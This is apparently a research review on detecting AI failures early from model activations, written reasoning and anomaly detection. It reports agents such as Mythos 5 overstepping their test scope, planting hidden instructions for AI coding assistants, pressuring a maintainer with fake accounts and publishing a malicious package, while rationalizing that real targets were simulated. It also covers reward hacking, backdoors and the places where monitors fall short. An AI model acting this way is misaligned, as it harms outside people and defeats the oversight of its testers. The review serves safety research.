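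The close match on commitment shouldn't be surprising, since the input fully determines the activations before the first output token. Much of the information in those activations isn't specific to one model. In *Context-Answer Metamodels*, He and Jiralerspong (2026) used activations from reading a prompt to forecast average activations during the answer. Forecasts for two newer models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, were almost as accurate when made from Qwen2.5's activations as from the newer models' own.

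The model was poor at predicting its own compliance. Sinha gave Qwen2.5-7B the same text and asked it to rate how likely it was that an attack was present and that it would comply. Its ratings detected the presence of an attack almost perfectly, but their AUROC for its own compliance was 0.615, and 0.442 on the other attack styles.

Tools that translate activations into words have not closed this gap. One such tool, a natural-language autoencoder, writes a description of each activation vector. Sinha found that a classifier predicted commitment with an AUROC of only 0.570 when trained on one description per vector, and 0.704 when trained on three. Some descriptions of runs about the yoga class mentioned trades and harvesting errors, which appeared nowhere in the text.

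Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested three of these tools on ordinary behavior that nobody had planted. In one example, Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 answers, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed two variables. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 many such transcripts and asked whether a proposed edit would change the behavior. Opus did no better with any of the tools than with the transcript alone. The tools' outputs often mentioned both the edited feature and the behavior, but almost never identified one as the cause of the other. This is evidence against general-purpose explanations of activations, but weaker evidence about a probe trained to predict one specific behavior.

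### How much the original computations add

Sinha compared activations with text. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) asked a narrower question, whether a monitor needs the activations from the run in which the behavior happened or whether the same model's activations on a similar text would do.

The researchers used stories from an online forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. A model read each story twice, with and without a hint about which answer the user preferred, and replied with a single token. The researchers kept only cases in which the model gave the hinted answer when it saw the hint. The monitor had to decide whether the model would have given a different answer without it. Knowing that the model had seen a hint could not help the monitor, because every case contained a hint and every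 answer agreed with it.

The monitors were small sets of extra weights that switched on after the answer and worked from the model's stored activations. Oldfield and colleagues trained them on the original conversation and on three altered versions. One had a reworded story, one had the original words pasted into a single message, and one was the original conversation with an added system prompt explaining that it was a replay. Every monitor had to predict the model's behavior in the original run.

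| Monitor's source | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original conversation | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Same words in one message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Added system prompt | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Reworded story | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Confidence in the original answer | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| The model's own untrained judgment | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

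The original activations gave the best results, but they beat the best altered version by only 0.004 to 0.014. For Gemma-4-12B, the margin of error on that difference included zero. Rewording the story worsened the results much more than changing its format did, so much of the useful information apparently depended on the exact words, which a monitor can access without the original activations.

In a second task, an agent reviewed a proposed code change, and a hidden prompt injection said that a human had already approved it. The original activations beat the best altered version by about 0.01 on both models tested. Simple confidence in the answer, which had done well on the forum stories, reached only 0.56 on Qwen3-14B but slightly outperformed every trained monitor on Gemma-4-12B.

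The benefit varied across cases. All the monitors did worse on cases where rewording the story changed whether the hint made a difference, but the monitor with the original activations often had a larger lead over the others there. The original activations also helped when the monitor saw only the run without the hint and had to forecast whether adding the hint would change the answer. This forecast is closer to a real warning because the model had not yet processed the hint.

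In both studies, most of the predictive information was available without the original activations, and models judged their own behavior poorly without training. The studies seem to differ on whether the original activations still give a small advantage, but Sinha's experiment could not have detected one. For Qwen, the difference between the probe and the word-frequency classifier had a margin of error of about ±0.05, several times the advantage that Oldfield and colleagues found. Their altered versions still passed through the same model, so their results do not show that a reader of the text alone would do as well.

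A text monitor cannot detect a relevant difference that lies only in the model's weights. Hollinsworth and colleagues had two models deny having the same hidden goal, one truthfully and one falsely. With the written reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, but a probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. Models can also differ in whether they commit to an action. On the same 240 attacked office tasks, Qwen2.5-7B complied 141 times and OLMo-2-7B 100 times. A classifier whose only input is the incoming text will give the same forecast for both models unless it is retrained for each.

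### What the negative cases were

An AUROC compares positive cases with negative ones, so its meaning depends on both. Suppose a detector recognizes exposure perfectly but has no information about commitment. It will always score an unsafe run above a clean one, and will score it above an attacked-but-safe run half the time. With Sinha's 99 attacked-but-safe runs among the negatives, its AUROC depends only on how many clean runs the tester adds:

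| Clean runs added | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 |
| 40 | 0.644 |
| 1,000 | 0.955 |
| 10,000 | 0.995 |

In the last row, the detector could catch every unsafe run with a false positive rate of about 1%, and still have no idea which attacks would succeed. The same arithmetic accounts for the overall AUROC of 0.736 that Sinha reports for the first Qwen probe when all the negatives are mixed together. A perfect score against the 40 clean runs and 0.629 against the 99 attacked-but-safe ones average to exactly that. (The 0.629 covers all three steps, unlike the 0.672 above.)

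Even a claim to detect exposure can depend on easy negatives. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, put malicious banners on screenshots of web pages and trained a probe on the activations of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that can read images. The probe separated attacked screens from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.998. The researchers then compared the malicious banners with others of the same size, color and position:

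| Negative cases | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Clean screens | 0.998 |
| Banner with no text | 0.990 |
| Banner with a harmless instruction | 0.718 |
| Banner with scrambled text | 0.489 |

The probe could not distinguish attacks from gibberish in the same style, so it had mostly learned to detect banners with writing on them. The test covered only 20 runs with one model, and given the score of 0.718, the probe may have been somewhat sensitive to meaning. When Li and colleagues hid attacks in text instead, a classifier that used four simple numbers scored 1.000. One of those numbers was how much longer the prompt was than its clean version, which was zero for every clean case.

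Dong and colleagues respond that a probe trained on few examples is more likely to learn such shortcuts, and they show that their probe generalized better with more training examples. But their negative examples were turns whose latest tool result contained no attack, so their tests don't show whether the probe would also flag a harmless instruction in an email.

Probes can also fail if their training data contained no attacks. In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) trained probes on ordinary AgentDojo runs to predict wrong tool calls, then tested them under attack. In the worst case, with Qwen2.5-14B, the AUROC was 0.431, so the probe rated correct calls as riskier than wrong ones more often than not. The model's average uncertainty per token of the call had an AUROC of 0.758, but it can be computed only after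 the model has written the call.

The most informative negatives for a claim about commitment are runs in which the model faced the same danger and behaved well, such as Sinha's attacked-but-safe runs. Hollinsworth and colleagues had some negatives of this kind in a sabotage test that gave agents a secret second task. Their negatives included steps an agent took after receiving the secret task but before starting on it, as well as runs with no secret task. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the text of the agent's actions. Both scored each step after the agent had taken it, so they could detect sabotage as it began but not forecast it.

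## Warning signs during generation and in recorded incidents

A monitor that runs while a model works can use information that was not available when the prompt arrived, such as the text written so far, the actions taken and the activations that produced them. But it is easy to find warning signs in hindsight, by searching the record of a run already known to have gone wrong.

### Detecting reward hacking as the model writes

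Reward hacking means exploiting how a task is graded instead of doing the task, for example by stuffing an answer with keywords that earn points. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, tested whether a monitor can detect it from a model's activations during generation. They fine-tuned two versions of each of three small open models, one on ordinary instructions and answers as a control, and the other on School of Reward Hacks, a public dataset of reward-hacking answers.

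At every generated token, the monitor records the residual stream in the model's last four layers. A sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a set of features of which only a few are active at once, converts each vector into features. A linear classifier then estimates the probability p that the token came from the hacking version. The monitor averages these estimates over the whole answer, or over the reasoning if the model reasons first:

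score = average of p over all tokens and the four layers

It flags the answer if the score is at least 0.5.

To test the monitor on models that were not used to train it, the researchers trained further versions on mixtures of ordinary and hacking examples. GPT-4o judged which answers were hacks. The table gives the monitor's F1 score for answers the models gave without reasoning first. F1 combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

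| Hacking examples in training | Falcon3-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (control) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

These scores are hard to interpret because F1 depends on how common hacks are, which the paper does not report. If 80% of the answers were hacks, a monitor that flagged every answer would score 0.89. The monitor scored lowest on the Llama version with only 5% hacking examples, which is probably one of the study's closest cases to a model that rarely hacks. It also did poorly on the fully hacking version of Qwen, even though it was trained on that version's activations.

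The training labels may be part of the problem. The classifier learned to identify which version of the model produced each token, whether or not the answer involved reward hacking. Models fine-tuned on different data probably also differ in tone and style, and the classifier could use these differences. Wilhelm and colleagues tested only one reward-hacking dataset, so it is unclear whether the monitor would recognize other kinds of hacking.

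To find out when the signal appears, the researchers had the models reason for about 64 to 512 tokens before answering. In Llama, the average score was highest early in the reasoning and then fell. In Qwen, it rose toward the end. It also rose late in the reasoning of the Falcon versions with 5% or 10% hacking examples, but was more even in the other Falcon versions. An alarm designed around Llama's early signal could therefore miss Qwen's later one.

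In all three models the signal appeared before the final answer, so it could serve as a precursor. But these curves are averages over many prompts, and the monitor classifies a response only after processing all the reasoning. Wilhelm and colleagues did not test an alarm based on just the opening tokens. They did compare hacks with honest answers from the same model, as a test of a precursor should, but only in models trained to hack.

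### When the model writes its plan down

Visible reasoning, the text a model writes before it answers or acts, can reveal a plan only if the model writes it down before carrying it out. Models that do something harmful often don't announce it.

Chacón Menke, Tan and Kamioka (2025), in *Annotating the Chain-of-Thought*, collected the reasoning of four open models on about 500 harmful prompts. They had another language model label each of the 52,473 sentences with up to three of 20 behaviors. Only 168 sentences stated an intention to comply with the harmful request, while 7,221 gave harmful details and 5,304 stated an intention to refuse or act safely.

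These are counts of sentences, so they don't show what share of harmful runs included a stated plan. A run could contain one sentence of intent followed by dozens of sentences of detail. Still, a monitor that relied on statements of intent would have had very few sentences to detect.

The reasoning did contain other useful signs. Final answers were 1.28 standard deviations more harmful when the reasoning included harmful details than when it did not, and 1.45 standard deviations less harmful when it suggested a safe alternative than when it did not. The absence of a safe suggestion was at least as informative as harmful details. Every prompt was harmful, so these differences do not come simply from comparing harmful requests with harmless ones.

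Chacón Menke and colleagues also used the labeled sentences to compute directions in the model's activations. They hope to use these to detect the same behaviors when a model does not write them down, but have not yet tested this. The direction for recognizing a harmful prompt was also active at the start of the reasoning on safe prompts, so by itself it would give false alarms.

Written concern about harm is an even less reliable sign. How often it appears depends heavily on the setting. It was missing from many attacking runs in UK AISI's replays of the July 2026 incident, but Järviniemi and colleagues found it in 40% to 99% of such runs, depending on the model, in 100 new simulated scenarios. Models that declined to attack often gave harm or the limits of the task as their reason, so a passage about harm can come before either an attack or a refusal.

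Reasoning can also be missing or altered by the time it reaches a monitor. In some replays, UK AISI had access only to summaries of the reasoning. Depending on the model, 15% to 45% of these transcripts contained a refusal to continue the task. Järviniemi and colleagues attribute the refusals to the model that wrote the summaries, so a monitor that relied on the summaries could wrongly classify the agent as having stopped.

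### What came before the attack in the UK test

In July 2026, UK AISI gave several models a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the player must break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. According to Anthropic, the institute had deliberately enabled internet access, which was its standard practice at the time, and the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic builds into its general releases were off. UK AISI later catalogued 19 actions the models took against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

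In the most serious case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target by tampering with software the target uses. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

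Several warnings appeared in plain text before Mythos 5 submitted the code. When a long task exceeds the amount of text a model can process at once, the system replaces the history with a summary, a step called compaction. The summary from just before the submission records that Mythos 5 had opened a third account on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, after two were suspended. It had used the third account to post a fake bug report with hidden instructions for AI coding assistants. The summary also lists a code change with a hidden malicious payload among the next steps.

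A person reading that summary would probably have noticed the warning sign without a probe, but nobody was monitoring the run closely enough to act on it. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said "You just don't test without monitoring" and called inadequate monitoring the common failure in several recent incidents.

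The summary may also have contributed to the attack. It called the real developers "personas" and described parts of the real internet as simulated. Mythos 5 had found the project by searching GitHub for words related to the exercise's theme, and then treated the match as evidence that the project was part of the exercise.

### What the replays changed

Järviniemi and colleagues restarted Mythos 5 from this summary with another model simulating the internet, so that no action could reach a real system. They first replaced the misleading words with neutral ones, then added up to 16 clarifications. Some removed details that Mythos 5 had misread, and others said explicitly that the developers were real or outside the exercise. In each version, they let Mythos 5 continue for up to 50 turns and separately asked it about the situation.

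With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but its behavior did not change. With all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 replays. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped most of the attacks, but Mythos 5 still continued in three of 25 replays.

The model's answer to a direct question thus did not predict what it would do. An operator who paused the run and was told by the model that the attack would hurt a real person might reasonably have expected it to stop. Five of the six other models in the main comparison also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would cause real harm. The finding depends partly on how the question is worded. When asked whether the developer was real, only Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 clearly attacked after answering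 correctly.

The quality of a model's justifications is a more promising sign. The researchers listed 15 invalid arguments that models gave for believing the developer was simulated. Mythos 5 gave more of them on average than any other model. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such files. All the invalid arguments favored continuing, which would be acceptable if the developer were simulated.

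When the researchers questioned Mythos 5 after every turn of the attack, it made invalid arguments more often as the attack went on. New evidence cannot easily explain the increase, because another model reviewed the results of the agent's actions and judged that they pointed away from a link between the developer and the exercise in 18 of 25 runs, and toward a link in only one.

Bad arguments that accumulate for the same conclusion could be a warning sign, but this experiment cannot show whether they are, because Mythos 5 attacked in all 25 runs and there were no harmless runs for comparison. Across models, the one with the most invalid arguments was also the most persistent attacker. This suggests a link, but does not show that such arguments distinguish a model's dangerous runs from its safe ones. The attack may also cause the increase, as the model justifies what it has already done.

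### Near-misses in harmless runs

Each of the 100 new scenarios placed a model in a simulated security exercise after several failed attempts to solve it. Järviniemi and colleagues measured how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and examined its reasoning in the runs where it didn't try to find out why.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it did not |
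|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 look equally safe in the middle column, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because of actual or expected obstacles, such as the difficulty of opening an account. It might attack if the obstacles were smaller or its abilities greater. Its reasons for stopping are a precursor at the level of the whole model, and a tester could find them before the first failure.

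The evidence that it predicts later failures is limited. Attack rates rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that a greater ability to overcome obstacles may partly explain this. However, Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tools' results were fabricated, so it could behave differently in a real exercise. The low rates for the newest Claude models are also uncertain because those models often suspected they were in an alignment test, though Mythos 5 mentioned that possibility in only 2% of its runs.

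An agent's earlier actions can also give warning, but some are weaker signs than others. Investigating an outside target is a weak sign on its own, because every model did it frequently, including the two that never tried to deliver malicious code. Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 54 of 200 runs and attempted delivery in about 16, so at most about 30% of the runs with a fake identity led to an attempt. Many of those runs might have gone further, since 153 of the 200 ended early at the model's text limit. An agent that creates a fake identity has also already gone outside its task.

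Lesser violations are too common to be much of a warning. In another analysis of its security evaluations, UK AISI found that every model tried to cheat some of the time.

### A plan visible for more than a thousand actions

Anthropic's own worst incident gives a better idea of how early a warning can come. Mythos 5, whose assigned target was a fictional company, reached the real internet at about its 30th action. Between actions 60 and 69, it decided to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. It then spent most of its time trying to get an account, and at around action 1,400 it published the package, which 15 outside systems installed.

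Mythos 5 had therefore written the plan in its reasoning more than 1,300 actions before the harm. At action 81, it noted that the site's defenses resembled those of the real internet. At action 82, it wrote that an upload to the real PyPI would be a real attack and unacceptable, but in the same passage it concluded that the site was probably simulated, and it carried on.

Anthropic later paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to the plan, it acknowledged the possibility in up to about 88% of its answers. The share had fallen to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package. A monitor that relied on such questions would have received its clearest warning more than 1,000 actions before the attack and almost none during it.

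This decline did not reflect the evidence. When separate copies of Mythos 5 examined each result from the transcript in isolation, they judged 79% to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model clearly identified such a sign in its reasoning after only 1% of its actions. It treated the results as part of a simulation after 72%, and after the rest it did not address whether the system was real.

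Anthropic tested new monitors that review a model's written reasoning after a run for sabotage or extreme recklessness. They caught the other incidents that Anthropic studied closely but would have missed this one, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that no real system was at risk. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught the behavior. To judge whether the live monitors would be practical, an operator would also need to know how often they block harmless work.

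In replays of this incident, the model's statements again changed more than its actions. Near the point where Mythos 5 committed to the plan, stronger evidence that the internet was real raised the share of runs that mentioned it might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share that took actions outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. The model abandoned its original route to PyPI only after it was told unambiguously that the system was live and public, and even then 22% of runs looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

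How recently the model had received a reminder of its limits made a large difference. Anthropic inserted a message restricting the model to the systems named in its task at different distances before a harmful action:

| Model turns since the reminder | Replays that stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

An operator can track this measure without interpreting the model's reasoning. The replays compared otherwise similar runs with different outcomes, so they are better evidence of a risk factor than anything found by reading the original transcript. But every replay began near a known harmful action, and most agents in ordinary use also go many turns without a reminder and do nothing wrong.

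### Internal measurements and the problem of hindsight

Anthropic also looked for signs that Mythos 5 internally represented its environment as real while writing that it was simulated. One tool it used was the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a particular word. In sentences describing the environment as simulated, activations linked to words such as "probably" and "perhaps" were elevated at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. This suggests unstated doubt, but the rate was only 1.4 times as high. The comparison was also between pieces of text, so it does not measure how often the same signal appears in runs that end well.

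A natural-language autoencoder, which translates a model's activations into descriptions, gave a more striking result. Of 234 actions where the model's reasoning explicitly described the environment as simulated, 44 (19%) had descriptions indicating that it was real. Anthropic does not compare this with the rate in harmless runs. The descriptions can contain invented details, and an agent in a properly isolated exercise might produce similar ones while doing nothing wrong. Anthropic treats both results as inconclusive.

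The same tool sometimes described the model as building a justification for continuing. Such descriptions appeared consistently in 103 of 2,430 follow-up answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. Anthropic points out that the model was openly arguing that it could continue, so the descriptions may only restate what it wrote.

For one incident, Anthropic compared answers that led to different actions. It asked the internal research model that had broken into outside systems whether the model would continue if it knew its target was real. In 225 of 300 answers, the model indicated it would not attack a real target, but in 210 of those it continued the task, usually by arguing that the target was simulated. The tool found a consistent sign of rationalization in 10 of the 210. It found no reliable sign in answers where the model accepted that the target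 was real and stopped.

This is the right kind of comparison, but only 15 of the 225 answers did not lead to further work on the task. If those 15 were the whole comparison group, there would be a 48% chance of finding the sign in none of them even if it were equally common in both groups. The sign also appeared in only 5% of the answers that led to further work, so a monitor based on it would have missed the other 95%.

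A search through one long transcript is likely to turn up a coincidence. The research model's run contained 1,329 actions, and the tool found a consistent sign of rationalization at only one point in the model's written reasoning. A detector that wrongly flagged one action in 1,000 would produce, on average, about one false flag in a run of that length. Investigators who already know the outcome may then read that flag as a warning. A state that appears before a known failure is a usable precursor only if it is much rarer in runs that end well.

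Some signs are too common to be useful warnings. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic found that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioral tests. An investigator could expect to find that thought before many kinds of failure, even if it was unrelated to them.

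A model's mistaken claim that the real world is a simulation is a better candidate for a warning sign. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that models expressed awareness of a simulation at a rate of 0.76% in internal use, whereas references to a simulation were constant in the PyPI incident. However, these observations come from different models doing different work. In security exercises, the claim is often true and so much more common, which means an alarm based on it would be least specific in the setting where these attacks occurred.

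The UK test allows a closer comparison, between the nine runs in which Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the challenge and 34 others with the same model, the same task and an open internet connection. Järviniemi and colleagues based their replays on one of the nine and did not compare them with the 34. Even if a sign appeared in all nine bad runs and none of the other 34, it could still occur, at 95% confidence, in up to about 8% of harmless runs.

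## Detecting unusual internal behavior without examples of the failure

Before a model's first failure, a developer has only runs that went well and no bad run to search for warning signs. Mechanistic anomaly detection uses only the good runs. A detector learns how the model processes inputs that the developer trusts, then flags any new input whose output the model seems to produce differently. This could in principle catch a failure that nobody has imagined, whereas building a probe from a known contrast, as Anthropic did for its sleeper agents, requires guessing what the failure will resemble.

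### Normal and abnormal reasons

Paul Christiano proposed the idea in 2022 in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. (ELK, or eliciting latent knowledge, is the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows.) In his example, cameras watch a diamond in a vault, and a model predicts what they will show. In the training data, the diamond appears on camera because it is in the vault. Then a robber swaps the diamond for a perfect fake between two frames of video. The model correctly predicts that the picture will not change, so its output looks normal even though the reason for it is different.

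Christiano wants to find inputs that a model handles in an unusual way, whereas ordinary outlier detection looks for inputs that are themselves unusual. An ideal detector would ignore a very strange prompt that the model processes by its usual methods, but flag an innocent-looking prompt that sets off a backdoor.

The main obstacle is that "a different reason" has no agreed definition. Erik Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, call finding a definition arguably the biggest part of the problem. The Alignment Research Center hoped to derive one from its work on explaining networks, but a researcher there reports that nobody has turned the idea into a mathematically well-defined conjecture and that the organization has mostly set it aside for now. Experimenters have instead tested whether simple statistics of a model's internals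 can separate two known ways of producing an answer.

### Distance from the trusted set

The standard statistic is the Mahalanobis distance. It measures how far an activation vector x lies from the average trusted one, taking into account how trusted activations normally vary:

distance(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here μ is the average of the trusted activations, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each activation varies and which ones tend to rise and fall together. Because of Σ⁻¹, a deviation counts for less in a direction where the trusted activations vary a lot.

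Suppose a network has only two activations, a and b. On trusted inputs, each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The formula becomes

distance² = (a² − 1.6ab + b²) / 0.36

| Input | a | b | Distance | Trusted inputs at least this far away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 2 | 2.1 | 11% |
| Q | 2 | −2 | 6.3 | 2 in a billion |
| R | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 87% |

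The last column assumes that the trusted activations follow a bell curve. P and Q are equally far from the average in straight-line distance, and neither has an extreme value of a or b. Q stands out because a and b move in opposite directions, which almost never happens on trusted inputs. R would pass the test regardless of what the model did next.

In a real model, ordinary variation can hide a deviation like Q's. The residual stream of a model with 8 billion parameters may contain 4,096 numbers. If they all followed a bell curve, the squared distance of a trusted input would average 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 90. Q's deviation would add only about 40 to the squared distance.

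Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) try to remove this noise in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*. They convert activations into the features of a sparse autoencoder, sort safe prompts into clusters, and compare each new prompt with the nearest cluster, using only 1% to 2% of the features. On six models, the plain Mahalanobis distance separated safe from unsafe data with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.91, and the better of their two methods scored 0.79 to 0.94. A linear probe trained on labeled unsafe examples scored 0.97 to 0.99, so having examples improved detection more than their method did. The probe's advantage could shrink on new kinds of attack, which anomaly detectors are meant to catch.

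### Alice and Bob

A test of Christiano's idea needs a model that can reach its answers in two known ways. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and Belrose (2023) fine-tuned models on 12 sets of questions with two possible answers. The models learned to answer accurately when the prompt mentioned Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it mentioned Bob. On addition problems, for example, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the sum, so 12 + 14 = 36 counts as true. The rule still often gives the right answer, so a detector can't succeed by only spotting mistakes.

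Mallen and Belrose trained a probe at each layer to predict the model's answer and combined the predictions into one short vector. They fitted a detector based on Mahalanobis distance to the vectors from Alice's easiest questions alone, because in practice people may be able to verify only easy answers. They then tested how well it distinguished Bob's hardest questions from Alice's hardest, and reported an AUROC of 0.94. A later progress report by the research group EleutherAI, where both worked, puts the average at 0.95, and close to 0.99 for tasks on which the models had learned a strong quirk.

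However, the detector could have reached a perfect score by recognizing the names. EleutherAI therefore replaced Alice and Bob with 16 names each and tested the detector on names not in its trusted set. On Mistral 7B, the change made detection harder on some tasks and much harder on several.

The group also tried detectors that come closer to measuring reasons. Attribution patching estimates how much the final answer would change if one part of the network, such as an attention head, produced its average output instead of its actual one:

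effect ≈ (average output − actual output) · (gradient of the answer with respect to that output)

For a yes-or-no question, the "answer" here is the difference between the "yes" and "no" logits. A head's output might look ordinary in Bob's contexts but determine the answer there, while having little effect on it in Alice's. The detector computes every head's effect on the answer and checks these effects for unusual patterns.

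Batch-level detectors examine a whole collection of new, unlabeled inputs at once. The best one, quantum entropy, rescales activations so that the trusted data vary equally in every direction. It then finds the direction in which the new batch varies most and scores each input partly by its position along that direction. As with the principal component analysis of the sleeper agents, a rare anomaly adds too little variance to stand out, so the method works better for failures that have already happened many times than for ones that have not happened yet.

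*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) reports these average AUROCs on the version with more names. The local outlier factor in the table compares an input with its nearest trusted neighbors rather than with the overall average.

| Detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
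| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution, Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Attribution, local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Activations, quantum entropy (batch) | 0.936 | 0.791 |

The attribution detectors did about as well as detectors using plain activations on Mistral and worse on Llama. Sparse autoencoder features, tested only on Llama, scored no more than 0.737. Most detectors that relied on activations succeeded and failed on the same tasks. Attribution gave a more independent signal and sometimes did modestly better than chance where activations failed completely, but simply combining the two did not improve the average score. A probe modeled on Anthropic's, built from common misconceptions and true statements, scored only 0.642 on Mistral.

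### Why the results were uneven

The averages hide large differences between tasks. Johnston and colleagues conclude that "no detector is effective across all models and tasks". This table gives the average and the best AUROC across detectors for three of the tasks:

| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
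| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |

Detection on Llama worked well for arithmetic and poorly for everything else. In its second progress report, EleutherAI calls the Llama models "unambiguously quirky" overall and concludes that a model could develop anomalous behavior of practical importance that these methods would not reliably detect. The group then made this line of work a lower priority.

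The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the averages make it look. Llama had not properly learned to answer differently for Alice and Bob on three of the five non-arithmetic tasks, so the detectors had no quirk to find. It had learned the quirk on the other two, city populations and sentiment. But most detectors also failed on sentiment with Mistral, so city populations is the only task where both models had the quirk and detection failed only on Llama. Still, one clear case shows that a model can have a quirk that all of these detectors miss.

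EleutherAI found that the distance between the two contexts in activation space explained the results well. It measured this separation at each layer as

separation = (distance between Alice's average and Bob's average)² / total variance of the activations

No detector did well when the separation was below 0.01, which means the averages differed by less than a tenth of the overall spread. Few did badly when it was above 0.1. Llama's separation was lower than Mistral's. The link between greater separation and better detection fits the sleeper agents, whose two modes were so far apart that even some random directions distinguished them.

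Computing the separation requires examples of Bob's behavior, so a developer who has seen only normal runs cannot use it to predict whether a detector will work. EleutherAI tested the variance of the model's output logits as a substitute that needs no such examples, but this variance accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in separation.

### Attributing an answer to trusted examples

The best recent results come from adapting influence functions rather than comparing activations. Researchers normally use influence functions to estimate how a training example affects a model's behavior. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) uses them to measure whether the model's behavior on a new input depends on its parameters in the same way as its behavior on a set of trusted inputs.

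The procedure repeatedly changes the model's parameters at random, keeping them close to their trained values. After each change, it records the loss on every trusted input and on the new input. The loss measures how improbable the original model's answer is under the altered model. The score is the average correlation between the new input's losses and those of each trusted input, and the procedure flags the new input if the score is low.

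Suppose four different changes to a model's parameters produce losses of 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a trusted input. If the same changes produce losses of 2, 4, 6 and 8 on a new input, the correlation between the two sets of losses is 1, which suggests that the model uses the same internal mechanisms for both inputs. If the losses on the new input are instead 3, 1, 4 and 2, the correlation is 0, so the changes that disrupt one answer have no consistent effect on the other.

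Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that this should work for any well-hidden mechanism. Planting a backdoor in parameters that normal answers also depend on would damage the model's normal performance, so a well-hidden backdoor must rely mostly on parameter directions that hardly affect normal answers. A test on a tiny image network with about 12,500 parameters narrowly supported the argument: a quantity that must exceed 1 for detection to succeed was 1.15. Nobody has checked the argument directly on a large model.

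The method did very well on backdoored language models. The middle column gives the highest AUROC among four detectors that use activations:

| Backdoor | Best activation detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger word, Gemma 2 2B | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Fixed trigger word, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| User is a software engineer, Gemma 2 2B | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Obfuscated, Gemma 2 2B | 0.910 | 1.000 |

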